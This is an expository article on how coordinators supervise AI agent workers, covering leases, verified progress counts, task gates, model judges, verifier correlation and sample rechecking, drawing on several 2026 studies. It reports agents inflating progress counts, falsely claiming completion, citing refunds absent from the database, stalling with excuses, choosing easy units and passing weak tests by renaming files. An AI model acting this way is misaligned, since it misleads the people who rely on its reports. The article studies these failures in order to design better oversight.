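A deadline for the whole task, measured in hours or minutes, avoids this and also catches the worker that delivers one file every 14 minutes. But it catches stalls slowly. With a two-hour deadline, the worker that blocked at minute 18 would keep the files for another 102 minutes. The two limits work best together because the lease on each file catches a worker that has stopped, and the deadline catches one that is too slow overall.

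Extending a lease when there is evidence of continuing work, like Marcus's extra time for merge conflicts, can reduce false expiries without giving every worker a longer lease. When the 15 minutes are up, the coordinator looks at the worker's files and processes. If file 4 now passes eight of its ten checks, up from five, or a long build is still producing output, the coordinator adds ten minutes, once. The blocked worker shows no such evidence and still loses the task at minute 33.

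Suppose again that 1% of healthy files take longer than 25 minutes. If the coordinator recognised every slow but healthy worker, the share of healthy jobs losing their claim would fall from 46% to 11%, the same as with a 25-minute lease for everyone. If it recognised four out of five, the share would be about 20%. A looping worker might appear to make progress, but it could gain only ten minutes per file.

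The evidence for renewing a lease has to come from something other than the worker's explanation, since the stalling agent in the scheduling experiment always had an excuse. The coordinator can pause the lease if it has confirmed that the worker is waiting for an approval, and resume it when the answer arrives.

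## Intermediate outputs that can be checked

If a worker can renew its lease only with a newly verified file, the lease tracks progress only as well as the coordinator counts verified files. If the coordinator counts a file again each time the worker resubmits it, or if the worker can split one easy file into five, the worker can keep its lease without getting closer to finishing the task.

### Counting verified work

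Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, describe a task by its environment $\mathcal{E}$, its objective $T$, a verifier $V$, a target count $N$ and a budget $B$ of steps. The verifier returns $V(x) = 1$ if it accepts work unit $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $D_t$ be the set of distinct units that the agent has submitted by step $t$. Verified progress is then

$$\text{valid}_t = |\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}|$$

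and the task is complete once this number reaches $N$.

In the 12-file example, $V$ runs a file's test and $N$ is 12. Suppose that by minute 40 the worker has made seven submissions: files 1 and 2 once each, file 3 three times, and file 4 twice, with file 4 failing its test both times. The worker reports seven converted files, perhaps because it counted submissions. It has submitted only four distinct files, of which three are valid.

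| Measure | Definition | The worker at minute 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress inflation | The reported count is higher than the verified count | Yes: 7 against 3 |
| Reported-count error | The gap between the two counts, divided by $N$ | 4/12, or 33% |
| Repeated work | Further attempts at a unit that has passed, or failed attempts that add nothing | 3 of 7 submissions |
| False completion | The agent ends the run and claims completion with fewer than $N$ valid units | Not yet |
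| Premature stopping | The agent ends the run or turns to the user with fewer than $N$ valid units, without claiming completion | Not yet |

If the worker now ended its run by reporting "All 12 converted", that would be a false completion with a count error of 75%. If it stopped to ask whether to continue, that would be premature stopping, and its count would still be inflated.

The reported count can also be too low, as the stage tags on τ²-bench often were. A worker that reports zero files when three pass has a 25% error and no inflation. The measure of repeated work counts the second failure of file 4 even if the worker edited the file in between, so it shows how much of the budget went into repetition, not whether the worker did anything wrong.

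### Refusing to end a run early

Cai and colleagues built PushBench, a benchmark in which each unit of work is fairly easy but finishing them all is hard. In 36 tasks, the agent searches a copy of one of three Python projects for items that fit a description and must submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 valid ones within 30 to 180 steps. Another 24 tasks are backlogs of 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking the columns of a data file, and each job has its own checker.

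The agents ran under three controllers, which are programs that carry out the actions a model proposes. The standard controller carries out every proposed action. The gated controller adds a gate, a rule that blocks a change of task state, such as a change to "done", until a verifier has run and passed. It also does not end the run or hand it back to the user while fewer than $N$ units are valid. The state-tracking controller has the same gate and also records what the agent has searched and submitted. It drops duplicates and moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page. In the backlogs, it directs the agent back to the first unfinished job.

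The table shows the share of the 36 search tasks that each model completed with each of two versions of the agent software.

| Model | Standard | Gated | State-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3%, 8% | 8%, 3% | 72%, 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 31%, 31% | 33%, 39% | 72%, 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 31%, 17% | 47%, 22% | 69%, 78% |

The gate alone helped little. In the only comparison the paper reports with a confidence interval, it raised success by 8.3 percentage points (interval −2.8 to 22.2). On the backlogs, no agent finished a task under either the standard or the gated controller. In one version of gpt-5.4's agent, 46% of the standard runs stopped early and 54% ran out of steps. The gate prevented the early stops, but every gated run ran out of steps. A coordinator that installs such a gate therefore still needs a budget or a lease, because a worker that can neither finish nor stop will otherwise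 hold its task forever.

State tracking completed between 25% and 50% of the backlogs. Some of its advantage comes from the controller doing part of the agent's work. On the search tasks with gpt-4.1, filtering out duplicates did no better than the gate, and remembering the searched pages raised success to 44%. The rest of the rise to 72% came from letting the controller make submissions from a buffer of documents that earlier searches had returned.

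The zeros on the backlogs also seem to depend on the software around the model. Under the standard and gated controllers, gpt-5.4 didn't pass one job in any backlog, but it finished 46% of the backlogs when it ran in Letta, a system that gives agents a memory. A further test set targets of one to five small coding repairs. The standard and gated agents finished nothing and state tracking reached about 40%, but Aider, an existing coding agent, finished 92% with or without the extra controller. A well-built agent may not need much help from the coordinator to keep going, but the coordinator still needs the count because it can't tell from outside which kind of agent it has.

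Commercial products also solved fewer tasks when the target was larger. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with gpt-5.4 each solved seven of nine search tasks with a target of 50, but only three of nine with a target of 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted, rejected and remaining items did not change these results. Nine tasks per condition is a small sample, and newer models may well do better.

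### What a work unit needs

A file with its own test is an obvious work unit. For most other tasks, somebody has to create the units, starting with a written acceptance test for each one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends settling the test before work begins and specifying the command to run, the expected exit status, the output files, a time limit and whether the network is available. Requiring an exit status of zero, which normally means success, is often not enough, because a test runner can return zero after finding no tests and a report generator can do the same after writing an empty file. The acceptance test for file 4 could therefore require that the runner carried out all ten checks and that the converted file isn't empty.

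The coordinator also has to tie each pass to an exact version of the output. If the worker edits file 3 after it has passed, the result no longer applies. The coordinator can detect the edit if it stored a hash of the file with the result, but not if it stored only "file 3: passed". Verified progress can therefore go down, which is inconvenient for a progress display but accurate. If the worker changes a module that files 1 to 3 all use, the count of verified files drops from three to zero until their tests have run again.

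The coordinator should record that the test ran, along with the versions of the output and the test, the environment, the time and the raw result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes three possible verdicts: accepted, rejected and indeterminate. The verdict is indeterminate when nothing shows that the test ran on the intended version, for instance because the test machine ran out of memory. The coordinator then repeats the check and neither credits nor blames the worker. It also records each repetition, because otherwise it could retry an unreliable test until the output passed by luck.

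Finally, another worker has to be able to continue from where the unit ends. A checkpoint is a saved intermediate state that has been checked and from which another worker can continue. After file 3, it would contain the three converted files, their test results and a list of the nine files that remain. It should also record what the worker has learned about the old format, so that the next worker doesn't have to work it out again.

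Anthropic's 2025 guidance on long-running agents combines several of these elements. A progress file records what has happened so far for the next session, the version history lets that session go back to a working state, and a feature list marks every required feature as passing or failing. The feature list comes closest to verified progress, but it is just another progress report if the agent that built a feature also marks it as passing. The list counts verified units when only a test run by the coordinator can change a mark.

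Smaller units lose less work when a worker fails, but every check takes time. Let $u$ be the minutes of work in a unit, $c$ the minutes that a check takes and $M$ the average working time between failures. Per minute of work, checking costs $c/u$. A failure at a random moment destroys half a unit on average, which costs $u/(2M)$ per minute. The sum is smallest at

$$u = \sqrt{2cM}$$

If a worker fails once in ten hours and a check takes one minute, the best unit length is about 35 minutes. If a check takes five seconds, the best length is ten minutes. The six-minute files in the example are therefore shorter than they need to be just to protect work. But short units also reveal a stall sooner, which the formula leaves out and which is often the better reason for using them.

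### From "done" to a finished task

When a worker reports that it has finished, it is a good time for the coordinator to run the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* builds this check into its task states, which separate the work from the attempts to do it. The work is the requested task, such as "convert these 12 files". It becomes eligible, gets an owner and ends as complete. An attempt is one worker's try, which goes from "created" through "executing" to "outcome ready" and then to verification. A worker's report can move its attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and completing the work requires evidence from another source.

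Suppose the worker reports "All 12 converted" at minute 40. Its attempt becomes "outcome ready", and the coordinator runs 12 tests, but only three pass. The attempt has failed, but the work stays open, and the coordinator can start a new attempt at the nine remaining files. If the attempt and the work shared one state, the same report would have closed the task. Separate states also help when a worker crashes, because the end of an attempt doesn't by itself change the state of the work.

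The case for the rule rests mostly on reasoning and the experience of a few companies, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges. Vercel, for example, sorts its agents' runs into success, flawed, blocked and manual, and publishes only the successes. One measurement comes from Mehta's analysis of 1,750 runs by four coding models, in which one model submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. A coordinator that counted each of that model's submissions as a completed task would have been wrong more than half the time.

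*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a platform for assigning work to agents on an organisation's computers. The central service waits for the result file as well as the worker's report, so the web interface may still show a task as "running" after the worker's software has reported it completed. In one inventory task that Hong traced from start to finish, the file on the worker's machine and the central copy had the same hash, so the service had received exactly what the worker produced.

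The label "running" then covers both an agent that is still working and one that has finished but whose file is missing. If the upload failed and nobody repeats it, the task could stay "running" indefinitely, which looks like a stall. A separate state such as "outcome ready", with its own time limit, would show the operator that the worker needs no restart and that the missing file is the problem. Somebody still has to test the result once the file arrives, because its arrival shows only that a result exists.

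### Keeping the state outside the worker

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) goes further by making the worker stateless. At the start, an LLM turns the goal into a sequence of stages, each with a gate that a program can execute. A version-controlled file stores the goal, stages, current position, number of attempts and history.

A scheduler then starts a fresh session for each step. The session reads the file, does one piece of work and runs the current stage's gate. If the gate passes, the position moves forward. If it fails, the system applies a known fix or tries something it can easily undo, up to a set number of attempts. After that, it records that it couldn't finish. The session saves the file at the end of the step, and its memory is then lost. A job that takes half an hour runs in the background while later steps check on it.

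This design prevents many of the failures that leave a task open with no work being done. A worker can't forget a claim that lasts for only one step. If a session hangs on file 4, the scheduler can end it and start another from the same file, losing at most that step. The design also reduces the amount of text agents read. An agent that carries its whole history rereads more text at every step, so the total over $T$ steps grows roughly with $T^2$, compared with $T$ if every step reads a file of limited size. This saving depends on keeping the file small, including the history it contains.

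Deng also proves that a run can't end in a false "done" under three conditions. A check that passes must really establish the condition it tests. The system must be unable to reach "done" without running and passing every gate on the way. And the gates together must imply the goal $G$:

$$\bigwedge_{s \in \text{path}} g_s \Rightarrow G$$

The proof follows almost directly from the conditions. It doesn't rule out gates that wrongly fail, which can leave correct work unfinished. The last condition is the hardest to meet because an LLM writes the gates and may leave out part of the goal. Before any work starts, a short script therefore compares the plan with the goal to find missing file names, tests and safety requirements, and then a small LLM checks for other gaps. If either finds a gap, the run stops.

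The main experiment used 20 small programming tasks and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. Three models ran each task five times, with a ten-minute limit per run. Reflexion is an agent that reviews its own attempts. StateFlow also moves through stages, but it can report success without passing an executed gate.

| | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
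|---|---|---|---|
| False "done" on SWE-bench Lite (750 runs each) | 0.67% | 10.27% | 33.73% |
| False "done" on the small tasks (300 runs each) | 1.67% | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| False "done", all 1,050 runs | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct "done", all 1,050 runs | 80 | 92 | 293 |

(For the 80, the paper's own table has 85, but its row then adds up to 1,055 runs, and the success rates that it gives elsewhere imply 80.)

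Although false reports of success on SWE-bench Lite fell from 33.73% to 0.67% of runs, Goal-Autopilot solved none of the tasks. It stalled in 745 of the 750 runs and falsely reported success in the other five. Over all the tasks, about 11% of its reports of success were false, compared with 47% for StateFlow. This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than in the headline figures.

The gates also didn't cause most of the stalls. In 866 of the 1,050 runs, the comparison of plan and goal stopped the system before any agent had done anything. StateFlow, which Deng treats as the same system without the executed gates, also lacked that comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the gates contributed. On the small tasks, where Goal-Autopilot did finish some work, the difference from StateFlow could be due to chance.

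Deng accepts the loss of coverage and argues that when nobody is watching, a stall is recoverable, while a wrong patch may reach other people before anyone checks it. That is a good argument for gates but a weaker one for this particular balance, since a system that never started a task would have had no false reports. The paper is a single-author preprint, and better models or a time limit longer than ten minutes might change the result considerably.

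### Weak tests and easy units

A count of passing units is only as reliable as the tests. If the test for file 4 checks only that a file with the new name exists, the worker can pass it by renaming the old file. An easy precaution is to run every test before the work begins, when it should fail. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026), a method of generating training tasks for agents, uses the same idea in one of its scores, which gives no credit for a required change that was already in place at the start. The coordinator should also run its own copy of the tests, which the worker can't edit.

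No precaution makes a test complete, so it helps to record only the narrowest claim that a run justifies, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises. For example, "File 4 passes its ten checks" stays true even if someone later finds an error in the file, and that person will know what the checks had covered.

Units can also be too easy. Cursor's agents avoided difficult tasks when they were free to choose, and counting finished units rewards this. If a worker has to convert any 12 of 20 files, it can pick the 12 simplest. Even if it is assigned 12 specific files, it can leave the hardest until last, so nine finished files can look like three quarters of the job when most of the work remains.

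PushBench results show that units of work counted equally can be very different. Under the state-tracking controller, agents completed all 18 runs of file-validation jobs but none of the 12 runs of consistency checks, where they passed only 0.33 jobs on average. A dashboard that added these jobs together would give little idea of how much work was left.

It helps if the coordinator writes the list of units before the work starts and requires every unit to be completed. It can put the risky units first, or weight units by how long similar ones took in the past. A worker that writes its own list may unintentionally make the job easier. In an early test of Goal-Autopilot, one goal was a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects malicious input. A weak model wrote a plan for a function that adds two integers. The worker wrote that function, passed every gate and reported success.

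Handing the list to the coordinator doesn't solve this if the coordinator is an LLM. Someone then has to compare the list with the original request. The check before Goal-Autopilot's first step was meant to do this. In a later pilot with 35 runs, that check blocked seven runs that, in Deng's judgment, would have produced correct work.

### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Twelve files can each pass their own test and still not work together as a program. For example, if file 2 writes dates in one format and file 7 expects another, the count of passing files can be 12 of 12 even though the task isn't done.

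Hao and colleagues give examples from office work. In one, Qwen3.6-27B had to plan four weeks of production after a supply problem. It identified that an expedited shipment would arrive earlier, but allocated 970 units of a part when only 770 were available. It also planned 3,920 kits, although their shared trays allowed only 3,250. In another, the model produced a training schedule and a matching list for publication. Both left out two of the six people due for training and assigned an instructor for 16 February whose credential expired on 12 February. Because both documents contained the same errors, checking that they agreed would not have revealed the problem.

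The paper represents such a task as a graph with three kinds of connection. Grounding links a decision to the evidence for it, such as the instructor's expiry date. Coupling links several parts to a condition they must meet together, such as the total of 770 units. Realization links a decision to every record that must change as a result. The first plan broke the coupling conditions even though many of its lines were reasonable on their own.

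A coordinator can make each coupling condition a work unit with its own test. For the 12 files, a thirteenth unit would pass only when the whole program runs on sample data. The coordinator can run this test after every file, so that a wrong date format shows up at file 7 rather than after file 12. It can't test every combination, since 12 files form 66 pairs, but it can test the whole program and the connections it knows about.

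This requires a list of the conditions. Hao and colleagues wrote the graph first and generated the task from it, but a coordinator starts with somebody else's request and has to find the conditions itself. They also used the graph to build training data and didn't test it as a way of supervising workers. In their examples, a second attempt by the same model on the same inputs met the conditions that the first had broken, so after a failed joint test, it may be worth having the same worker try again before switching to another.

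### Work whose value shows late

Some work can't be tested halfway through. A researcher may spend two weeks on an idea that fails, and a software design may look good until the system has ten times as many users. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers need feedback during the run and don't directly apply where a person can judge progress only at the end. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that code can pass its tests today and cause maintenance costs months later.

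Such work still produces intermediate outputs that a coordinator can check. For example, a unit of work could be "compare method A with method B on this data set and deliver the script and the results" instead of "find a better method". It passes if the script runs and reproduces the reported numbers, whichever method wins. A negative result then counts as progress, so the worker has less reason to present a failed idea as a success.

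These units show that work took place and that others can repeat it, but not that the question was worth asking. An agent could run 50 reproducible comparisons that nobody needs, which is the problem of easy units again, except that no test would catch it. For work without an executable test, such as architecture proposals, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a separate evaluation by people or models whose reliability as judges has been measured.

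A lease that only verified units can renew suits this kind of work badly, because it would push the worker towards whatever it can finish before the lease expires. A fixed budget with a review date fits better. The coordinator could give a research agent three days, require a saved script and results for each comparison, and have a person decide at the end of the second day whether the direction still makes sense. If the agent has stopped working, the reviewer will notice at that point at the latest, because the agent will have nothing new to present. But it may have held the task for two days by then, whereas a worker whose next file fails to appear can be caught within 15 minutes.

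## Who checks the work, and what the checker can see

A file with its own test is easy to check because the coordinator can run the test itself. Much of what agents produce has no such test, so a model or a person has to judge it. How far the coordinator can trust that judgment depends on how capable the checker is, what evidence it can see, and whether the worker can alter that evidence.

| Checker | Evidence it reaches | Can the worker alter it? |
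|---|---|---|
| The worker itself | Its own context, including anything it has misread | Yes, it wrote much of it |
| Another model reading the transcript | The worker's messages, plus any tool results and files in the transcript | It writes the messages and chooses which commands to run |
| A model with tools | The output, the source files and anything it can run | Only files the worker can write to |
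| A program reading the outside world | Database records, test results, sign-ups | Only by changing the world, if it has no write access to the records |
| A person | Whatever they open, which may be only the final report | The report, yes |

Suppose the worker in the 12-file example reports that file 4 now passes its test. A model reading the transcript may find the test's output but can't check whether the worker has edited the file since. A model with tools can run the test again, and a simple program can do the same with much less compute. A person who reads only the report has less evidence than the model reading the transcript.

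### One agent and three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent and its task the same and changed only who decided whether its work counted as progress. The agent edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated sign-ups from four properties of the site, such as its size and the number of steps. It used the same random numbers throughout each run, so chance could not turn an improvement into a decline.

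The simulator ran on a separate network. Before each run, the experimenters confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from it. They searched the agent's output for that string after every cycle and never found it.

Each run had six cycles and used one of three evaluators. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and the evaluator accepted it or rolled it back. The first evaluator relied on the agent's own claim. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs, for a total of 54 cycles.

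The site started at an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cases, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| | Agent's own claim | Model reading the transcript | Measured sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that brought no improvement | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Highest sign-ups reached, on average | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
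| Sign-ups at the end, on average | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last column follow from that evaluator's rule, which was to accept exactly the changes that raised the count. The judging model's figures are measurements, but they come from few cases. The published rates imply that it accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of eight improvements. It was still more selective than relying on the agent's own claims, which meant accepting every change.

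The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, but the larger page reduced sign-ups by 23. It rejected two rewrites because their links seemed broken, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could read the page's size and text in the files, but not how much each property affected sign-ups.

In one run that relied on the agent's claims, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent's changes in those cycles were plausible and effective, so its claims were correct. It then added customer praise, an email field and a named testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, though its own record listed six improvements.

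### When the output shows whether the task is done

Park and Choi also tested the same judge on a task where they expected it to succeed. The site had to meet five requirements that anyone with the files could check: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. This time the judge accepted no unproductive changes and rejected no productive ones. Half the changes accepted on the agent's own claim still brought no improvement, because nobody compared the claim with the requirements.

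The judge therefore needed only evidence that settled the question, not more ability, to check the second task. In an earlier version of the experiment, the judge received shortened files, and 17% of the changes it accepted on this task were unproductive. That error disappeared when it received the complete files, the changes and its past verdicts.

Withholding the exact sign-up figures from the agent also made little difference. In three further runs, the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted each change, and the site ended at 110.0 sign-ups on average instead of 113.0. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rolling back harmful changes.

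This paper is a preliminary draft about a pilot with one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per condition. The experimenters also changed their definition of a false acceptance. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect. None of the three evaluators had any false acceptances under it, because every bad change that the first two accepted had done damage. The paper reports both definitions.

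A more serious concern is that the experimenters built the simulator, so they determined how often a plausible change would fail. They respond that real websites behave similarly, and cite research in which about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible did not improve the metric. That research supports the direction of the result but not the specific percentages.

A check can also measure the wrong outcome. When the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address, sign-ups rose. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. That is a good reason on a real website, but the experiment counted the rejection as a mistake. A coordinator that checks only sign-ups will accept such changes.

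### Judges that read about work instead of looking at it

Even when a task has a definite end state, a model that reads only the transcript can miss a failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), an airline agent reports a $686 refund that isn't in the database. A database query would reveal this. Using several prompts, Advani instead asked five models to judge from transcripts whether the agents had completed their tasks.

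He measured the judges' performance with AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a second benchmark, where they saw only sequences of software calls, the best score was 0.54. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better, but they would still lack access to the database.

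A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it had not seen in training. When flagging the same number of runs, such classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. They need labelled examples from the same kind of work, and they might miss false successes from a worker that changed its wording. They are useful for choosing which runs to check properly.

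False successes were also much rarer when someone else could see the result. They made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the outcome. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that the customer's ability to check caused the difference.

Showing a judge more of the transcript at once can make it reject more correct work without catching more errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) gave a judge stretches of one to eight steps, some with planted errors. The judge caught every error at both one step and eight, but the share of error-free stretches it rejected rose from 49% to 100%. At eight steps it rejected everything, so its verdict carried no information.

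### A verifier with its own workspace

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the checker access to the evidence. The checker runs on the same model as the worker but has its own workspace with the source files, tools for reading and calculating, and written instructions on common errors in particular kinds of output. It receives ten attempts at the same task.

Suppose the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts use a draft report and give 100 million dollars. A third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. A majority vote would choose the wrong figure, and it would not correct the currency, which all three attempts have wrong.

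VeriHarness's resolver investigates claims on which the attempts differ. It checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the figure is 120 million. Its challenger tests claims that all the attempts share and looks for requirements they all missed. It finds in the source file that the amounts are in euros. The resolver and challenger work in separate contexts. An agent with a fresh context then compares their evidence, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. It also lists the claims it could not settle.

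Zhang and colleagues analysed tasks from banking, law and consulting to see whether agreement between attempts suggests that an answer is correct. When all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

The table shows average scores across five benchmarks of office and coding work. The same model did the work and the checking.

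| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, without checking | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with the same tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt, chosen using the grader's scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. Tools alone gave about half the gain that VeriHarness achieved by choosing an attempt, so a verifier also needs guidance on what to check. The chosen attempts still scored about ten points below the best available ones, so the verifier often failed to identify the best attempt.

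Choosing among attempts helped mostly when they disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, Claude's choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 points above it when they all gave the same answer. The challenger never refuted a correct shared claim, but it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step.

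This limits how much a coordinator can rely on such a verifier when a worker makes only one attempt. With no competing answers to investigate, the verifier has to work out for itself where the result might be wrong.

Choosing one of the ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and correcting it as well roughly tripled the cost. Without discounts for text the model had already processed, choosing would have cost $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Claude. Generating the ten attempts cost more, roughly $40 per task, since Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or about $4 each. For a team that would otherwise run its worker once, most of the added cost therefore comes from the nine extra attempts.

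### When the worker and the checker make the same mistakes

A checker adds little if it misses the errors that the worker tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much it matters when an output has to pass several checks that tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and each check accepts all of the correct outputs and, on average, 30% of the incorrect ones. If the checks made their mistakes independently, only 0.24% of the outputs that passed five checks would be incorrect. If their verdicts on incorrect outputs had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 4.7%.

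The reason is that the first check removes the errors that are easy to catch. The next one then faces mostly errors that already fooled a similar checker. If the checkers can never detect a share $s$ of the false outputs, and a share $p_0$ of all outputs is correct, then even unlimited checks can't raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct above

$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,s}$$

With $p_0$ at 50% and $s$ at 10%, the limit is about 91%. Real checkers also reject some correct outputs, so further checks can make the result worse. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but studies of real models have found strongly correlated errors.

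Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

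independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Choosing a checker from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product data, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Models can also favour work from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models preferred their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after accounting for answer quality. A different type of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)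 found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the fast model that Yu and colleagues tested in text-based games.

Other evidence suggests that strong models can make quite different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. These results don't directly contradict Kohli's, because overlap is a different measure from correlation, and checking work against specific requirements is a different task from judging sentences. A team can find out whether its own checkers make the same mistakes by having both judge the same known errors.

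*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. These figures for the Claude and mixed pairs also come from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0–42.7%.

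Song's paper is a single-author preprint, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the errors automatically. Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Claude did on its own work. A second model is therefore worth adding if it is good at reviewing, but not just because it comes from a different developer.

Adding judges also doesn't show how good they are. *Pramana* (2026) points out that measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, and if a stronger judge supplies those, someone has to check that judge too. Tests and database records don't entirely solve this, since people choose what to test and record, but they let a coordinator rely on something other than another model's opinion.

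### Rechecking a sample

If checking every unit is too expensive, the coordinator can recheck some of them. Suppose a worker delivers 12 files and three are false, meaning that they don't do what the worker reported. The coordinator chooses four at random and checks them thoroughly. There are $\binom{12}{4} = 495$ possible samples, and $\binom{9}{4} = 126$ of them contain only good files. The chance of finding at least one false file is therefore

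$$1-\frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} = 1-\frac{126}{495} \approx 75\%$$

The table shows how this changes with the size of the sample.

| Files rechecked | Chance of finding a false file if three are false | Chance if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | 91% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 83% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the check always recognises a false file. If it recognises only 70% of them and its mistakes are independent, the chance of detection with a sample of four falls from 75% to 57%. The sample also has to be chosen at random after delivery, because a worker that knew in advance which four files would be checked could get those right and neglect the rest.

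Checking a sample is much more likely to reveal that something is wrong than to find everything that is wrong. A sample of four files contains one of the three false ones on average, and has only a 1.8% chance of containing all three. If the coordinator replaced the false file it found and accepted the others, it would usually leave two false files in place.

Sampling saves more work in large batches. With 120 files, of which 30 are false, a sample of four still has a 69% chance of finding one. If a share $f$ of a large batch is false, the number of files needed to find at least one with probability $P$ is about

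$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false file, a checker needs to sample 11 files if a quarter are false, 59 if one in 20 is, and 299 if one in 100 is. Sampling can therefore catch a worker that routinely makes things up, but it is poor at catching rare errors.

The coordinator has to check every unit if a single false one could do serious damage, such as by deleting customer records, if later work builds on each unit, or if verified units renew the worker's lease. A reasonable compromise for the 12 files is to run the quick test on all of them and have a person or a model with tools review four of those that pass.

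### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking can cost as much as the work itself. To review a translation properly, for example, someone may have to read both texts as closely as the translator did. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the damage an error would cause. Let $p$ be the share of units that are false, $r$ the share of these that the check catches, $d$ the damage from one undetected false unit and $c$ the cost of a check. Checking a unit pays if

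$$p\,r\,d > c$$

Suppose a thorough check of one file takes six minutes, as long as converting it, and catches every error. If a quarter of the files are false, the check saves time overall when an undetected error would waste more than 24 minutes. If only one in 100 is false, the error would have to waste more than ten hours. At that lower rate, a five-second test saves time if an error would waste more than about eight minutes.

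Some results are easier to confirm than to produce. Finding the cause of a bug may take hours, but rerunning the test that used to fail takes seconds. Similarly, a query can show whether a refund exists, and a script can recompute the total in a spreadsheet.

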